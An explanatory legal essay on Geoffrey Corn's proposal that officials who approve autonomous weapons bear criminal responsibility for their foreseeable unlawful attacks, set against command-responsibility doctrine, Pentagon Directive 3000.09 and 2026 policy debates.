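# Geoffrey Corn on who answers for attacks by autonomous weapons

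## Corn's starting point: how the law makes commanders answer for soldiers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. When such a weapon kills people unlawfully, lawyers have to work out whether the officer who deployed it, the official who approved it, or anyone else committed a crime. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and retired army lawyer, proposes that criminal responsibility for foreseeable failures should fall mainly on the official who approved the weapon. He calls this procurement responsibility. His argument starts from the reasons the law makes officers answer for what their soldiers do.

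Corn served for 21 years as a US Army officer and a final year as a civilian legal adviser, according to Texas Tech University's profile, *Geoffrey S. Corn*. He began as an intelligence officer and was later chief prosecutor for the 101st Airborne Division, supervisory defence counsel for the western United States, and the Army's senior adviser on the law of war. He moved to Texas Tech in the summer of 2022, as Ramsey (2022) reported in *Saluting Our Veterans*. He holds the George R. Killam Jr. Chair of Criminal Law there and directs the Center for Military Law and Policy. In his writing, Corn draws on his military career, reasoning from how units train and how officers lead, and says little about how autonomous weapons' software would work.

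Corn first set out the proposal in a 20-page working draft, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: Legal Consequences of "Taking the Man Out of the Loop"* (2014). The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2014) introduced the draft to the public debate in *Readings*, describing it as rough but worth close attention. Much of the theory behind the proposal is in an article Corn wrote that year for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of "responsibility" in responsible command* (2014), which discusses only human soldiers. The fullest version of the proposal is Corn's book chapter *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016).

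### The weapon and the attacker's duties

*Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is much the same as the one above. The definition remains contentious, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in American policy. Read broadly, the definition includes some old and simple devices. Corn calls an anti-personnel mine "quintessentially autonomous" because weight or movement sets it off without anyone making a decision at that moment. His own subject is the narrower and more advanced category of machines whose artificial intelligence replicates human reasoning, so that they judge a situation somewhat as an infantryman would.

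Whoever attacks, by whatever means, has to respect the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how wars are fought (also called international humanitarian law). Three of its duties matter most here:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A gunner may shell an enemy battery but not the market beside it.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sniper would fail this test.
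- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low. A training lesson from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Command responsibility* (2002), has a unit discover a marked hospital in an area where its own artillery is due to fire; a good commander radios at once to cancel.

### Responsible command

The person who has to apply these duties is often a frightened 20-year-old, and the law's main safeguard is his superior. Responsible command is the requirement that fighters serve under a superior who trains, directs and disciplines them. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 made it a condition of lawful belligerent status. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates and to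 have a disciplinary system that enforces the law. People who meet the condition are combatants and may take part in hostilities. A civilian who takes up arms outside such a structure can be punished for that alone.

Corn regards being subject to a commander's discipline as the condition that really separates combatants from everyone else. He points to civilians who accompany an army in the field. They could easily carry arms openly, wear a distinctive sign and obey the law, and they are entitled to prisoner-of-war status if captured. But they have no commander with disciplinary power over them, and the law does not count them as combatants. He concludes that the law allows only people under military discipline to perform tasks that require discretion which, if abused, could lead to a violation.

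The 2014 article explains what such a commander has to do. Corn defines discipline there as both obeying orders that may get soldiers killed and respecting the legal limits on their own power. The Japanese troops who took Nanking and the German units that murdered prisoners of war had plenty of obedience, but Corn denies that either was a model military unit. He adds that armies that fight this way tend to lose their tactical gains through strategic setbacks.

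A commander cannot instill obedience to the law by lecturing. Soldiers learn by doing, so Corn wants legal limits built into the same drills that teach them to fight, until compliance is close to instinct. He thinks the threat of prosecution will do little to restrain a soldier in extreme danger, who may well care more about surviving the next minute than about a possible trial. The hardest thing to drill is the change of attitude required at capture, when a soldier trained to see the enemy as a target must start treating the same man as a human being under his protection.

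### Two routes to a commander's guilt

The doctrine of command responsibility backs this duty with criminal liability. It makes a superior liable for subordinates' war crimes that he knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. Corn identifies two theories of liability in the doctrine. Under the first, a commander shares the criminal intent and assists the crime by an act or omission, so he is guilty as an accomplice. Under the second, he does not share the intent but is guilty because the crimes were foreseeable and he culpably failed to prevent them.

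Other lawyers would classify the first theory differently. Guénaël Mettraux, in the Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility*, insists that command responsibility is only liability for failing to act, not a form of complicity. The disagreement hardly affects Corn's proposal, which he builds on the second theory alone.

He traces that theory to *In re Yamashita*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1946. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines, was charged with failing to control his troops, not with committing or ordering their crimes. The prosecution listed 123 acts by those troops, including massacres in Batangas Province that it said had killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians. A commission of five American officers heard 286 witnesses, convicted him on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to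 hang, according to the opinion on Justia. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and he was hanged on 23 February 1946, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

The Court decided only that the charge described a real violation of the law of war, because a commander has a duty to take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control his troops. It did not weigh the evidence. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, the Court reasoned, much as Corn later did, that the law of war presupposes that commanders will prevent violations by controlling operations, and that its protection of civilians would largely fail if they could neglect this without punishment. The Court cited as authority the old Hague condition that a lawful force have a commander "responsible for his subordinates".

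Two justices dissented, and both dissents bear on how strong a precedent the case is. Frank Murphy thought the Hague phrase might mean only that an officer answers to some higher authority. Article 43 has since supported Corn on this point, because it makes the command responsible both to its own side and for its subordinates' conduct. Murphy also protested that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and then charged him with "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". Wiley Rutledge noted, in a passage reproduced by the French history website PHDN, that the majority nowhere expressly made knowledge essential to guilt. The "should have known" test is therefore more Corn's reading of the case, which is a common one, than something the Court spelled out.

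The majority remarked that nobody claimed the commission had punished Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control. So the majority and Murphy both accepted that a commander is liable only for what he has the power to control, but they disagreed about how much power Yamashita still had.

The modern text is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It sets one test for military commanders (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*) and another for all other superiors (University of Nottingham, *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*). Under both, the crimes must result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

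| Element | Military commander | Other superior, such as a civilian official |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces | Effective authority and control over the subordinates |
| Knowledge | Knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
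| Subject matter | No separate requirement | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution | The same |

The knowledge row matters most for Corn, because the people who approve weapons are often civilians. A general can be guilty if he didn't know about his soldiers' crimes but should have, while a minister who didn't know must have deliberately ignored clear information. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes the test for ministers as a higher standard.

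The wording of the knowledge standard is contested even for generals. Mettraux explains that under customary law a commander must have known or "had reason to know", meaning he had some information that put him on notice. The "should have known" standard also covers a commander who had no such information, and it has drawn serious criticism. The ICRC factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* treats the various formulas as essentially one idea, constructive knowledge. Corn speaks throughout of what was objectively foreseeable, which puts him at the end of this range that demands the most of commanders.

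### From the soldier to the machine

Corn begins his argument about machines by claiming that soldiers are themselves autonomous weapon systems, which he admits may sound inhuman. A rifleman uses his own reasoning to decide whom to shoot, and no training can rehearse every situation he will meet. Corn uses the term "compliance confidence" for how sure one can be that a soldier or weapon will act within the law of armed conflict. That confidence can never be complete for a soldier, but nobody thinks it unlawful to send soldiers into battle.

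According to Corn, the law tolerates the risk because it presumes that responsible command will keep the soldier's judgment within bounds. Basic training only lays the foundation. The unit commander continues the training, sets the tone of the unit and punishes early lapses. Corn says that, historically, war crimes have usually stemmed from the climate in a unit, the orders it receives and the way its leaders react to the first signs of trouble, all of which the commander controls.

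The threat of prosecution gives a commander a personal reason to prepare his soldiers properly. If he does, their later crimes are objectively unforeseeable, and he does not answer for a soldier who commits them anyway. This is consistent with the 2014 article's doubt that the threat means much to a soldier with seconds to decide, because it can still influence a commander who has months to prepare that soldier.

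A field commander, meaning the officer who decides to use a weapon in an operation, cannot influence an autonomous weapon the way he can a soldier. He did not train it and cannot drill it or set it an example. He will "merely unleash" it when its advertised capability suits the situation, and must otherwise trust its judgment. Corn's argument rests on a premise he states in a footnote, that imputing a subordinate's crime to a commander presupposes that the commander could have influenced the subordinate in a way that would have averted it. Where he could not, the threat of prosecution cannot improve his conduct. (A commander who uses a weapon intending to break the law is guilty whatever the weapon.) Yamashita's judges had argued over a general who had lost control of his army, whereas Corn's field commander never had that kind of control over the machine's reasoning.

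The closest human parallel Corn finds is a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat without training with his new unit. His commander, like one who uses an autonomous weapon, has to rely almost entirely on training that others provided. But Corn thinks even this comparison is too generous to the machine, because the soldier can sense what his unit does and does not tolerate and take it to heart. His superiors begin to influence him, for better or worse, as soon as he arrives, and even a very short time with them can shape his judgment.

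The contrast may be less sharp than it seems. Anderson, who broadly agrees with Corn, points out that commanders constantly depend on things they cannot check. A pilot fires a missile over the horizon, and a crew below decks fires at coordinates that someone else supplied. On this view, the autonomous weapon is an extreme case of the same dependence. The premise also holds better for the machine's reasoning than for the result of an attack, since the commander still chooses when and where to release the weapon. Corn concedes that commanders will work within set criteria for use, but he expects them to have very little influence beyond that.

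### Why Corn opposes a ban

Corn wants strict limits on autonomous weapons but thinks an outright ban would be a mistake. If a machine can comply with the law as reliably as a soldier does, he sees nothing in the law of armed conflict against using it. He also doubts that a ban would hold, given how much commanders want to spare their troops and how much manufacturers stand to earn. His more distinctive worry is that if the law forbids methods that make military sense, armed forces may come to treat it as a fiction, or profess respect for it while working around it. Anderson welcomed Corn's frankness, particularly his insistence that winning a war and protecting one's own troops are respectable reasons to develop a weapon.

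Corn's own example of anti-personnel mines seems to weaken the claim that a ban is unrealistic, since many states have banned them although the United States still saw a use for them. He explains that mines cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and that many officers thought them not worth the risk. That reasoning would justify banning weapons that fail the legal test, and Corn would keep those out of service too. If artificial intelligence never reaches the necessary judgment, he writes, no leader may authorise such a weapon. But he rejects a ban that would apply even to a machine that passed the test. He also suspects that opponents may get some of what they want without a treaty, because commanders who rely on the initiative of trusted subordinates may not want to give a mission to anything else.

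In 2016 Corn called the soldier-like machine "arguably speculative" and did not expect armed forces to be able to buy one in the foreseeable future. Anderson had also thought Corn's answers best suited to machines far more advanced than any then in prospect. Simpler machines arrived first. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous drones have since killed people in Ukraine. These drones meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but show no sign of reasoning as a soldier does.

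## Before fielding: testing the weapon and naming the official who answers for it

A field commander cannot train an autonomous weapon the way commanders train soldiers, so Corn wants others to finish checking how it makes decisions before the commander receives it. Legal approval of a new rifle or bomb is normally only a preliminary step, because its lawful use depends mostly on the people who later decide when, where and how to fire it. With an autonomous weapon, lawful use depends mostly on the people who develop and buy it. Corn therefore sets three requirements for the development phase, and he wants the official who approves the weapon to be criminally liable if the checks were inadequate.

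### Defining the weapon's job

Corn first requires the command that wants the weapon to define precisely what effect it seeks, how the weapon will produce it and what limits will apply to the weapon's use. He borrows the army's formula of "task and purpose". A unit's task might be to breach an obstacle, and its purpose to let friendly forces through. An autonomous weapon's task might be to find and suppress enemy air defences, or to attack ground forces in a populated area so that friendly soldiers do not have to go in. The second task demands far more judgment than the first, and lawyers cannot assess a weapon until they know which task it is for.

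Two existing weapons show how much the danger to civilians depends on where a weapon is used. The Phalanx is an automatic gun that defends American warships against incoming missiles. Corn points out that it is no better than an anti-personnel mine at telling an enemy from a civilian or a friend. Yet many states have banned mines, while the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. He explains that hardly anything except a real attack looks like a fast, low-flying missile heading for a ship at sea, and civilians are rarely close by. Mines lie where anyone may step on them, and the United States has tried to make its remaining mines acceptable partly by restricting where troops may lay them.

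Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, also analyses autonomous weapons by mission. Two of the missions are protection and terrain denial, which are roughly what the Phalanx and the mine are used for.

A suitable setting can make up for a machine's lack of judgment, but only while the weapon stays in that setting. A gun that is safe on the open ocean might be dangerous beside a busy airport. Corn sees the same problem with soldiers, since a unit trained for high-intensity combat may be badly prepared for peacekeeping. He cites abuses by American soldiers in Kosovo, after which an inquiry faulted their training.

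### Demanding more confidence than for a soldier

The second requirement is a set of national standards for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Each state must build them into development and procurement and refuse to field any autonomous weapon that fails them. Corn wants the standards to give a state more confidence in the weapon's compliance than it has in that of a soldier who has completed his training for deployment.

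He gives two reasons. The first is that people's defects can stay hidden until it is too late. His example is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, the American soldier who massacred Afghan civilians in Kandahar in 2012. Corn thinks experts can examine artificial intelligence objectively and "debug" it with far more certainty than is possible with a human being. The second reason is that a commander has to stake his mission on a weapon he can barely influence.

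Corn wants stronger evidence, but he does not expect the machine to outperform a good soldier at every task. An infantryman in close combat has to decide quickly who is an enemy and has no time to weigh civilian harm as carefully as a headquarters staff can, so Corn would not demand such careful weighing from a machine that replaces him. Corn does want the machine to recognise when wounds or surrender have put an enemy out of the fight, and to judge when it should offer an enemy the chance to surrender. If the machine meets the standard, he sees no reason to restrict it to non-lethal force.

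### Reviewing the weapon

The third requirement is a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Corn notes that it began such reviews two years before the treaty was adopted in 1977. Very few states have a robust review programme. He suspects many buy their weapons from a small number of producers and assume the producing country has already checked them. Each state is still responsible for its own review.

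The article gives little guidance on method, so Corn adds his own requirements. He would require every state that wants autonomous weapons to have a formal review programme, staffed by lawyers with expertise in the law of armed conflict. These lawyers must get the chance to study the artificial intelligence in depth, and engineers must explain it in terms that a lawyer can question. The lawyer then advises the approving officer on whether the weapon can do its defined job with minimal risk of unacceptable error.

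Minimal risk does not mean zero risk, which no army demands of its soldiers. But Corn argues that a weapon must not enter service if the technology cannot meet the requirements, or if nobody can validate the claim that it does. Anyone who wants to field the weapon therefore has the burden of proof. Corn says that how to validate such a weapon is a complex question, and he leaves it to others.

### How much testing would be enough

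Corn gives no figures, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a weapon makes a wrongful attack with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with *n* failure-free trials. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*.

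A hundred trials without a wrongful attack cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without one. If one occurs, they need about 4,700 in all. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since an army that made 10,000 attacks at that rate would expect about ten wrongful ones.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Three thousand runs through the same simulated street provide little evidence of how the weapon would perform on other streets, or against an enemy who has learned how to fool the sensors. The trials are also hard to score, because although testers can usually agree on whether the weapon shot a civilian, experienced military lawyers may disagree about whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. And a state would need to estimate how often soldiers make mistakes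 in the same situations to show that the machine deserves more confidence than a soldier.

Corn's optimism about debugging is only partly justified. A machine is easier to test than a person because engineers can copy it and put it through the same scene repeatedly, changing one detail at a time, which nobody could have done with Bales. But debugging ordinarily means finding and correcting a faulty instruction. Modern artificial intelligence learns from examples, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that no programmer wrote individually. Engineers may see that it fails without finding a particular fault to remove, and retraining it to fix one error can introduce another. Such a system can have latent defects, just as a person can, and every copy will share them.

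Pentagon policy already allows for the possibility that testing will miss things. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an edition of its Directive 3000.09, requires evidence before fielding that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon if it behaves in unintended ways in later operations. The directive also calls for monitoring after fielding and for new tests when the software changes. Corn's focus on the moment of approval tends to obscure these later checks.

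### Procurement responsibility

Under procurement responsibility, the military or civilian official who approved a weapon would be criminally responsible if an attack by the weapon in service violated the law of armed conflict and the procurement process had been objectively inadequate to ensure compliance. Corn limits this liability to "objectively foreseeable" failures, meaning those a competent official should have anticipated. An official could not avoid liability by ordering few tests and learning little from them, but he would not be guilty merely because the weapon had killed civilians.

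Suppose a ministry tests a weapon only in open desert and then approves it for street fighting. If the weapon mistakes families sheltering in a doorway for gunmen, the failure was foreseeable and the official who approved it would be liable. The official would not be liable if the weapon had passed thorough tests in realistic streets and then failed because of an enemy trick that no expert had imagined.

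Corn's wording leaves unclear whether an official is guilty if he approves a weapon after careless testing and it then fails in a way that even careful testing would have missed. In one place Corn writes of foreseeable technological failures, and by that standard the official would not be guilty. In another he writes of an insufficient process, and by that standard the official seems to be guilty. The first standard fits better with the rest of Corn's argument, which is about punishing people for harm they could have prevented.

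Corn wants it to be clear that the officials who approve a weapon, not technicians or lawyers, are ultimately responsible for validating it. Engineers shape the machine's judgment much as a drill sergeant shapes a recruit's, and legal advisers decide which tests of lawfulness to apply. The approving official usually lacks that kind of influence, as does the field commander, whom Corn excused for that reason. But the official can refuse the weapon, demand more tests or narrow its permitted uses. Corn expects the threat of personal liability to make officials cautious. An official still depends on what his experts tell him, however, and if they conceal a defect, he may have had no way to foresee the failure.

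Corn admits that the existing doctrine of command responsibility cannot support this liability. Procurement officials rarely command anyone, and even a civilian superior answers only for subordinates he has authority to direct. Corn's proposal would therefore change the law. He bases it on the doctrine's purpose, which is to make commanders prepare their soldiers properly. For an autonomous weapon, the decisive preparation happens before fielding, so he thinks the threat of liability should apply to whoever controls that stage. This is a good reason for lawmakers to create the liability, but it does not show that a court could impose it today.

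Anderson broadly accepted this reasoning in his 2014 response, and agreed that an autonomous weapon needs a higher level of validation than a soldier. He argued that a commander cannot check each piece of information the machine uses, so the commander's confidence has to rest on the design of the whole system. Responsibility then runs in a chain from the procurement process down to the commander who uses the weapon. Anderson suspected that he would frame the accountability mechanisms differently from Corn, but he attributed the difference to expecting less advanced machines than Corn did.

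### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Corn thought that the Pentagon was already moving in his direction, and he cited the first edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). He said it required any autonomous weapon to be capable of judgment analogous to a human's whenever distinction or proportionality was at stake. But the directive says that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Neither its policy nor its review guidelines require the machine itself to reason like a person.

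Corn also wrote that the policy required some human involvement in the targeting loop, but the directive lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 edition kept the phrase about human judgment and missed an opportunity to clarify it.

Corn's claim that the directive puts the main checks before fielding is better supported. Under the 2023 edition, most autonomous weapons need approval before fielding from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that lawyers have completed a review. If the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets later change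 substantially, it needs a new approval. The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability, but it requires another under secretary to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds.

These rules make it harder to identify Corn's single approving official, because three people share the decision and each could say that he relied on the other two. Some weapons also skip their review. An operator-supervised weapon like the Phalanx, which defends a crewed ship against objects rather than people, goes through ordinary procurement instead. The directive does not cover mines.

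The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review and its requirements for urgent military need. In 2012, the Department of Defense did not allow this waiver to cover the legal review. It dropped that exclusion in 2023, though a separate provision still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Corn's rule against fielding an unvalidated weapon has no exception for urgency. A deputy secretary who waived the testing requirements would be an obvious candidate for procurement responsibility if a foreseeable failure followed.

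### The push for speed in 2026

The Pentagon's leaders have since put more weight on speed. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, set out its strategy for artificial intelligence in a memo of 9 January 2026. The memo instructs the department's leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means roughly how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It lists testing and certification among the areas where leaders must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is departmental policy rather than statute, so the board seems to have the authority to waive its requirements.

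The memo also calls for the armed forces to receive the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. It covers AI models in general and does not require weapons to use them. But if a weapon did depend on such a model, each replacement could require new testing. Completing 3,000 trials in 30 days would mean running 100 a day, which is easy in a simulator but very hard on a firing range.

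The memo resembles Corn's proposal in calling for "single accountable leaders" for its seven leading projects, one of which uses AI agents in work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out attacks. But the monthly progress reports on these projects will focus on how fast they deploy the technology, whereas Corn wanted to give officials a personal reason to slow down when the evidence was weak.

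The 2023 directive may no longer be in force. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the danger of a hasty revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

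Corn leaves each state to set its own compliance standards, which would make it harder to hold procurement officials responsible in states with weak ones. An official who had followed weak standards would argue that his process was sufficient. The word "objectively" suggests that a court could reject this defence and ask what a competent official would have done, but Corn does not say where the court would find a benchmark other than the state's own rules.

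Congress may supply one for the United States. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's review process into law and set testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Barrier Removal Board could not waive requirements set by statute. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would make it harder for an official to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a similar failure. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

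## At deployment: what the commander who uses the weapon answers for

After an official approves an autonomous weapon, an officer in the field still has to decide whether to use it. Corn expects the approval to come with criteria for where the officer may release the weapon. Within those limits the choice is his, and he can always send soldiers instead.

An officer who sent an autonomous weapon into a village to kill the villagers would be guilty like any other perpetrator, and prosecutors could convict him without relying on the doctrine of command responsibility.

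Holding a commander liable for violations he did not intend is harder, because Corn makes that liability depend on influence over the subordinate, and he thinks a commander lacks such influence over an autonomous weapon. Corn does not discuss a commander who carelessly exceeds the approved criteria. Suppose an official approved a weapon for open country, and a commander short of troops sends it into a town. The commander knew the limit and could have kept to it, so Corn's premise about influence gives no reason to excuse him.

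### Whether responsibility moves or spreads

Corn describes his reform in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He writes that the focus of accountability "must shift" from the field commander to the officials who procure the weapon. Two sentences later, he proposes applying the doctrine to those officials "and not only to fielding commanders". By "fielding commanders" he seems to mean the officers who use the weapon.

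The talk of a shift and Corn's reasoning about influence both suggest that the official replaces the commander as the person liable for unintended violations. He also writes that the procuring commander, not the one in the field, has genuine responsibility for the machine's judgment.

"Not only" suggests instead that the official answers alongside the commander. Corn also calls his proposal an extension of the doctrine and insists that "not just the employment but also the development and procurement" of these weapons must fit within responsible command.

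The difference would matter if both people were careless. For example, an official might approve a weapon after poor testing, and a commander might release it beside a market on the busiest day of the week, where it mistakes delivery vans for military trucks. Only the official answers for the deaths if responsibility has moved from the commander to him, but if it has spread to both of them, each answers for his own failure.

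The chapter as a whole makes more sense if responsibility is spread between the official and the commander, because there would be little point in giving commanders criteria for using the weapon if they could ignore them without consequence. The official would then answer for how well the machine judges, and the commander for where and when he relied on its judgment. Corn never explicitly divides responsibility this way, but the division is consistent with both of his statements.

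### The judgments left to the commander

Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility: A Model for Defining Meaningful Human Control*, gives an example that shows how much the commander still decides. Miller, a US Army lawyer, imagines a weapon that hunts enemy tanks and misidentifies civilian objects slightly more often than a human would. Its commander can still choose:

- where it hunts, for instance only on stretches of road far from towns, with hospitals and crowded districts marked as places it may not fire on
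- when it hunts, such as the hours when civilian traffic is light
- how many civilians it is likely to meet, which roadblocks can reduce
- how long it may go on hunting
- whether a human supervises it and can stop it, and whether it continues or ceases attacking if jamming cuts the link
- whether to use something else, such as helicopters whose pilots can better tell fighters from civilians in the towns

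An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it meets. If 2,000 of them pass through its hunting area in a day, it will make two wrongful attacks on average. If the commander confines it to a remote stretch of road for two hours before dawn, when 20 pass, the average falls to 0.02. To get the same result on the busy road, engineers would have to cut the error rate to one in 100,000. Testers would then need about 300,000 trials without a wrongful attack to demonstrate that rate, instead of about 3,000 for the original one.

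The commander in this example has prevented nearly all the expected harm without changing the machine's reasoning. Corn's premise is about whether a commander could have influenced the subordinate, and Corn assumes that influence means shaping the subordinate's judgment. With a machine, keeping it away from civilians may be more effective.

Some of Corn's remarks imply that the commander has more influence than he acknowledges. He wants the weapon to be able to offer an enemy the chance to surrender, partly so that the commander can tailor its effects to the mission. He accepts that proportionality would be a minor concern in places with few civilians. He also says Pentagon policy requires a design that lets humans intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

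Treating the machine as a subordinate raises another difficulty. In a footnote about enemy capture of an autonomous weapon, Corn calls the weapon "a piece of equipment". If it is equipment, the officer who releases it is carrying out an attack and personally owes the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. A prosecutor would not have to show that he failed to control somebody else.

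Michael Carey takes this view in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that the war in Ukraine has made it impractical to have a human approve every attack, because jamming cuts the link to the drone and operators face more targets than they can properly consider. Carey would have the commander divide a map of the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a weapon may have there and for how long. The commander loads these limits before launch, and the weapon can follow them using its own clock and navigation even after losing contact.

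After a bad attack, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the map cell correctly and whether honest testing supported the weapon's reliability rating. The commander would answer for the map, and the people who tested and approved the weapon would answer for the rating. This is close to the division of responsibility that Corn's two statements seem to require.

Carey's scheme helps least with the machine Corn has in mind, which might replace infantrymen in a populated area, because there may be no cell free of civilians to confine it to. The commander can refuse to release it or choose a quieter time, but once it is among civilians he has to rely on its decisions. Corn's claim that the commander has very little influence is therefore fairly convincing for a robot soldier in a town, but much less so for a weapon that hunts tanks on an open road.

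### What others would require of the commander

Many states want a rule requiring meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what such control means. Miller defines it as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Designers would have to make weapons that commanders can understand, confine in time and space, and investigate after unexpected actions. A commander would have to learn how often the weapon misidentified targets in tests and add controls accordingly. Corn's commander largely trusts the machine's abilities without checking them, but Miller says a commander may be criminally liable if she accepts a superior's assurances when she should have known they were unreliable.

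Miller agrees that a commander is not liable for a failure she could not have foreseen. But he thinks a failure can be unforeseeable only the first time, and that a commander who keeps using the weapon after that without investigating risks prosecution. This is a little too simple, since a weapon can fail in a new way each time, and an officer in one brigade may never hear what happened in another.

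In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) proposes spreading that knowledge through a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. The database belongs to a four-part scheme of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. The armed forces would train and certify the people who plan for and operate autonomous weapons. Policy would set which level of command may release each type. A division or joint task force would control the most controversial weapons, and a brigade or even a battalion would control others. Before a mission, the commander's staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

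Deveraux argues that if a certified staff has planned a lawful attack in this way, the commander has exercised the "appropriate" human judgment that Pentagon policy demands. That would give commanders a clearer standard than they have now. But a staff can complete a checklist badly, so an investigator would still have to ask whether its answers were reasonable. Deveraux also sees accountability mainly as finding out what went wrong and learning from it. He wants unintended attacks investigated, but he does not think each investigation has to end with the army firing a commander, and he says little about criminal guilt.

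The US government also holds the commander responsible but resists a fixed rule on human control. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of human judgment and control. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In the American view, commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor the weapon and intervene when required, and both remain accountable, along with the people who design or approve the weapon.

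That list resembles the reading of Corn in which responsibility spreads, although it creates no new crime for officials. Under the proposed wording, a commander would have to act honestly and carefully. "Good faith" alone would be a weak test, because an officer can sincerely believe that a street is empty without having checked. Much would therefore depend on how strictly a court interpreted "care".

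Gary Corn, a different scholar and former chief lawyer at US Cyber Command, worries more about blaming commanders too readily. In *De-anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he observes that the law of armed conflict judges people's decisions rather than the results of their attacks. It does not impose strict liability, which would make a commander guilty whenever the weapon did something unlawful. He thinks it would be wrong to hold a commander accountable for a malfunction, or for an error whose risk procurement officials and weapons reviewers had already accepted. But the commander would have to stay within the approved parameters and could not ignore odd behaviour by the weapon, because failing to monitor it can make later violations foreseeable.

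Geoffrey Corn would excuse the commander in many of the same cases, but would then ask whether the approving official was to blame. Gary Corn proposes no such liability. He compares the errors of military AI with those of precision-guided munitions, which also sometimes miss.

Geoffrey Corn also discussed strict liability for commanders in a conversation filmed in Florence on 22 March 2026. The research centre CILRAP (2026) lists the "risks" of imposing it among the topics, along with weapons review procedures for AI systems.

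Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, come closest to Geoffrey Corn's proposal. They think a commander cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI-enabled systems are carrying out various tasks within a mission. They would ask instead whether he acted as a reasonable commander would. That test would require armed forces to train officers widely in when, where and at what risk they may use such weapons, so that a commander's peers could judge his decision.

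If a violation was objectively foreseeable, Jenks and Roff would make acquisition officials criminally liable, "and not the commander". This transfers responsibility more clearly than anything in Corn's chapter. They would also hold the people responsible for weapons review accountable, who could include lawyers, whereas Corn wants the official who makes the decision to bear the final responsibility.

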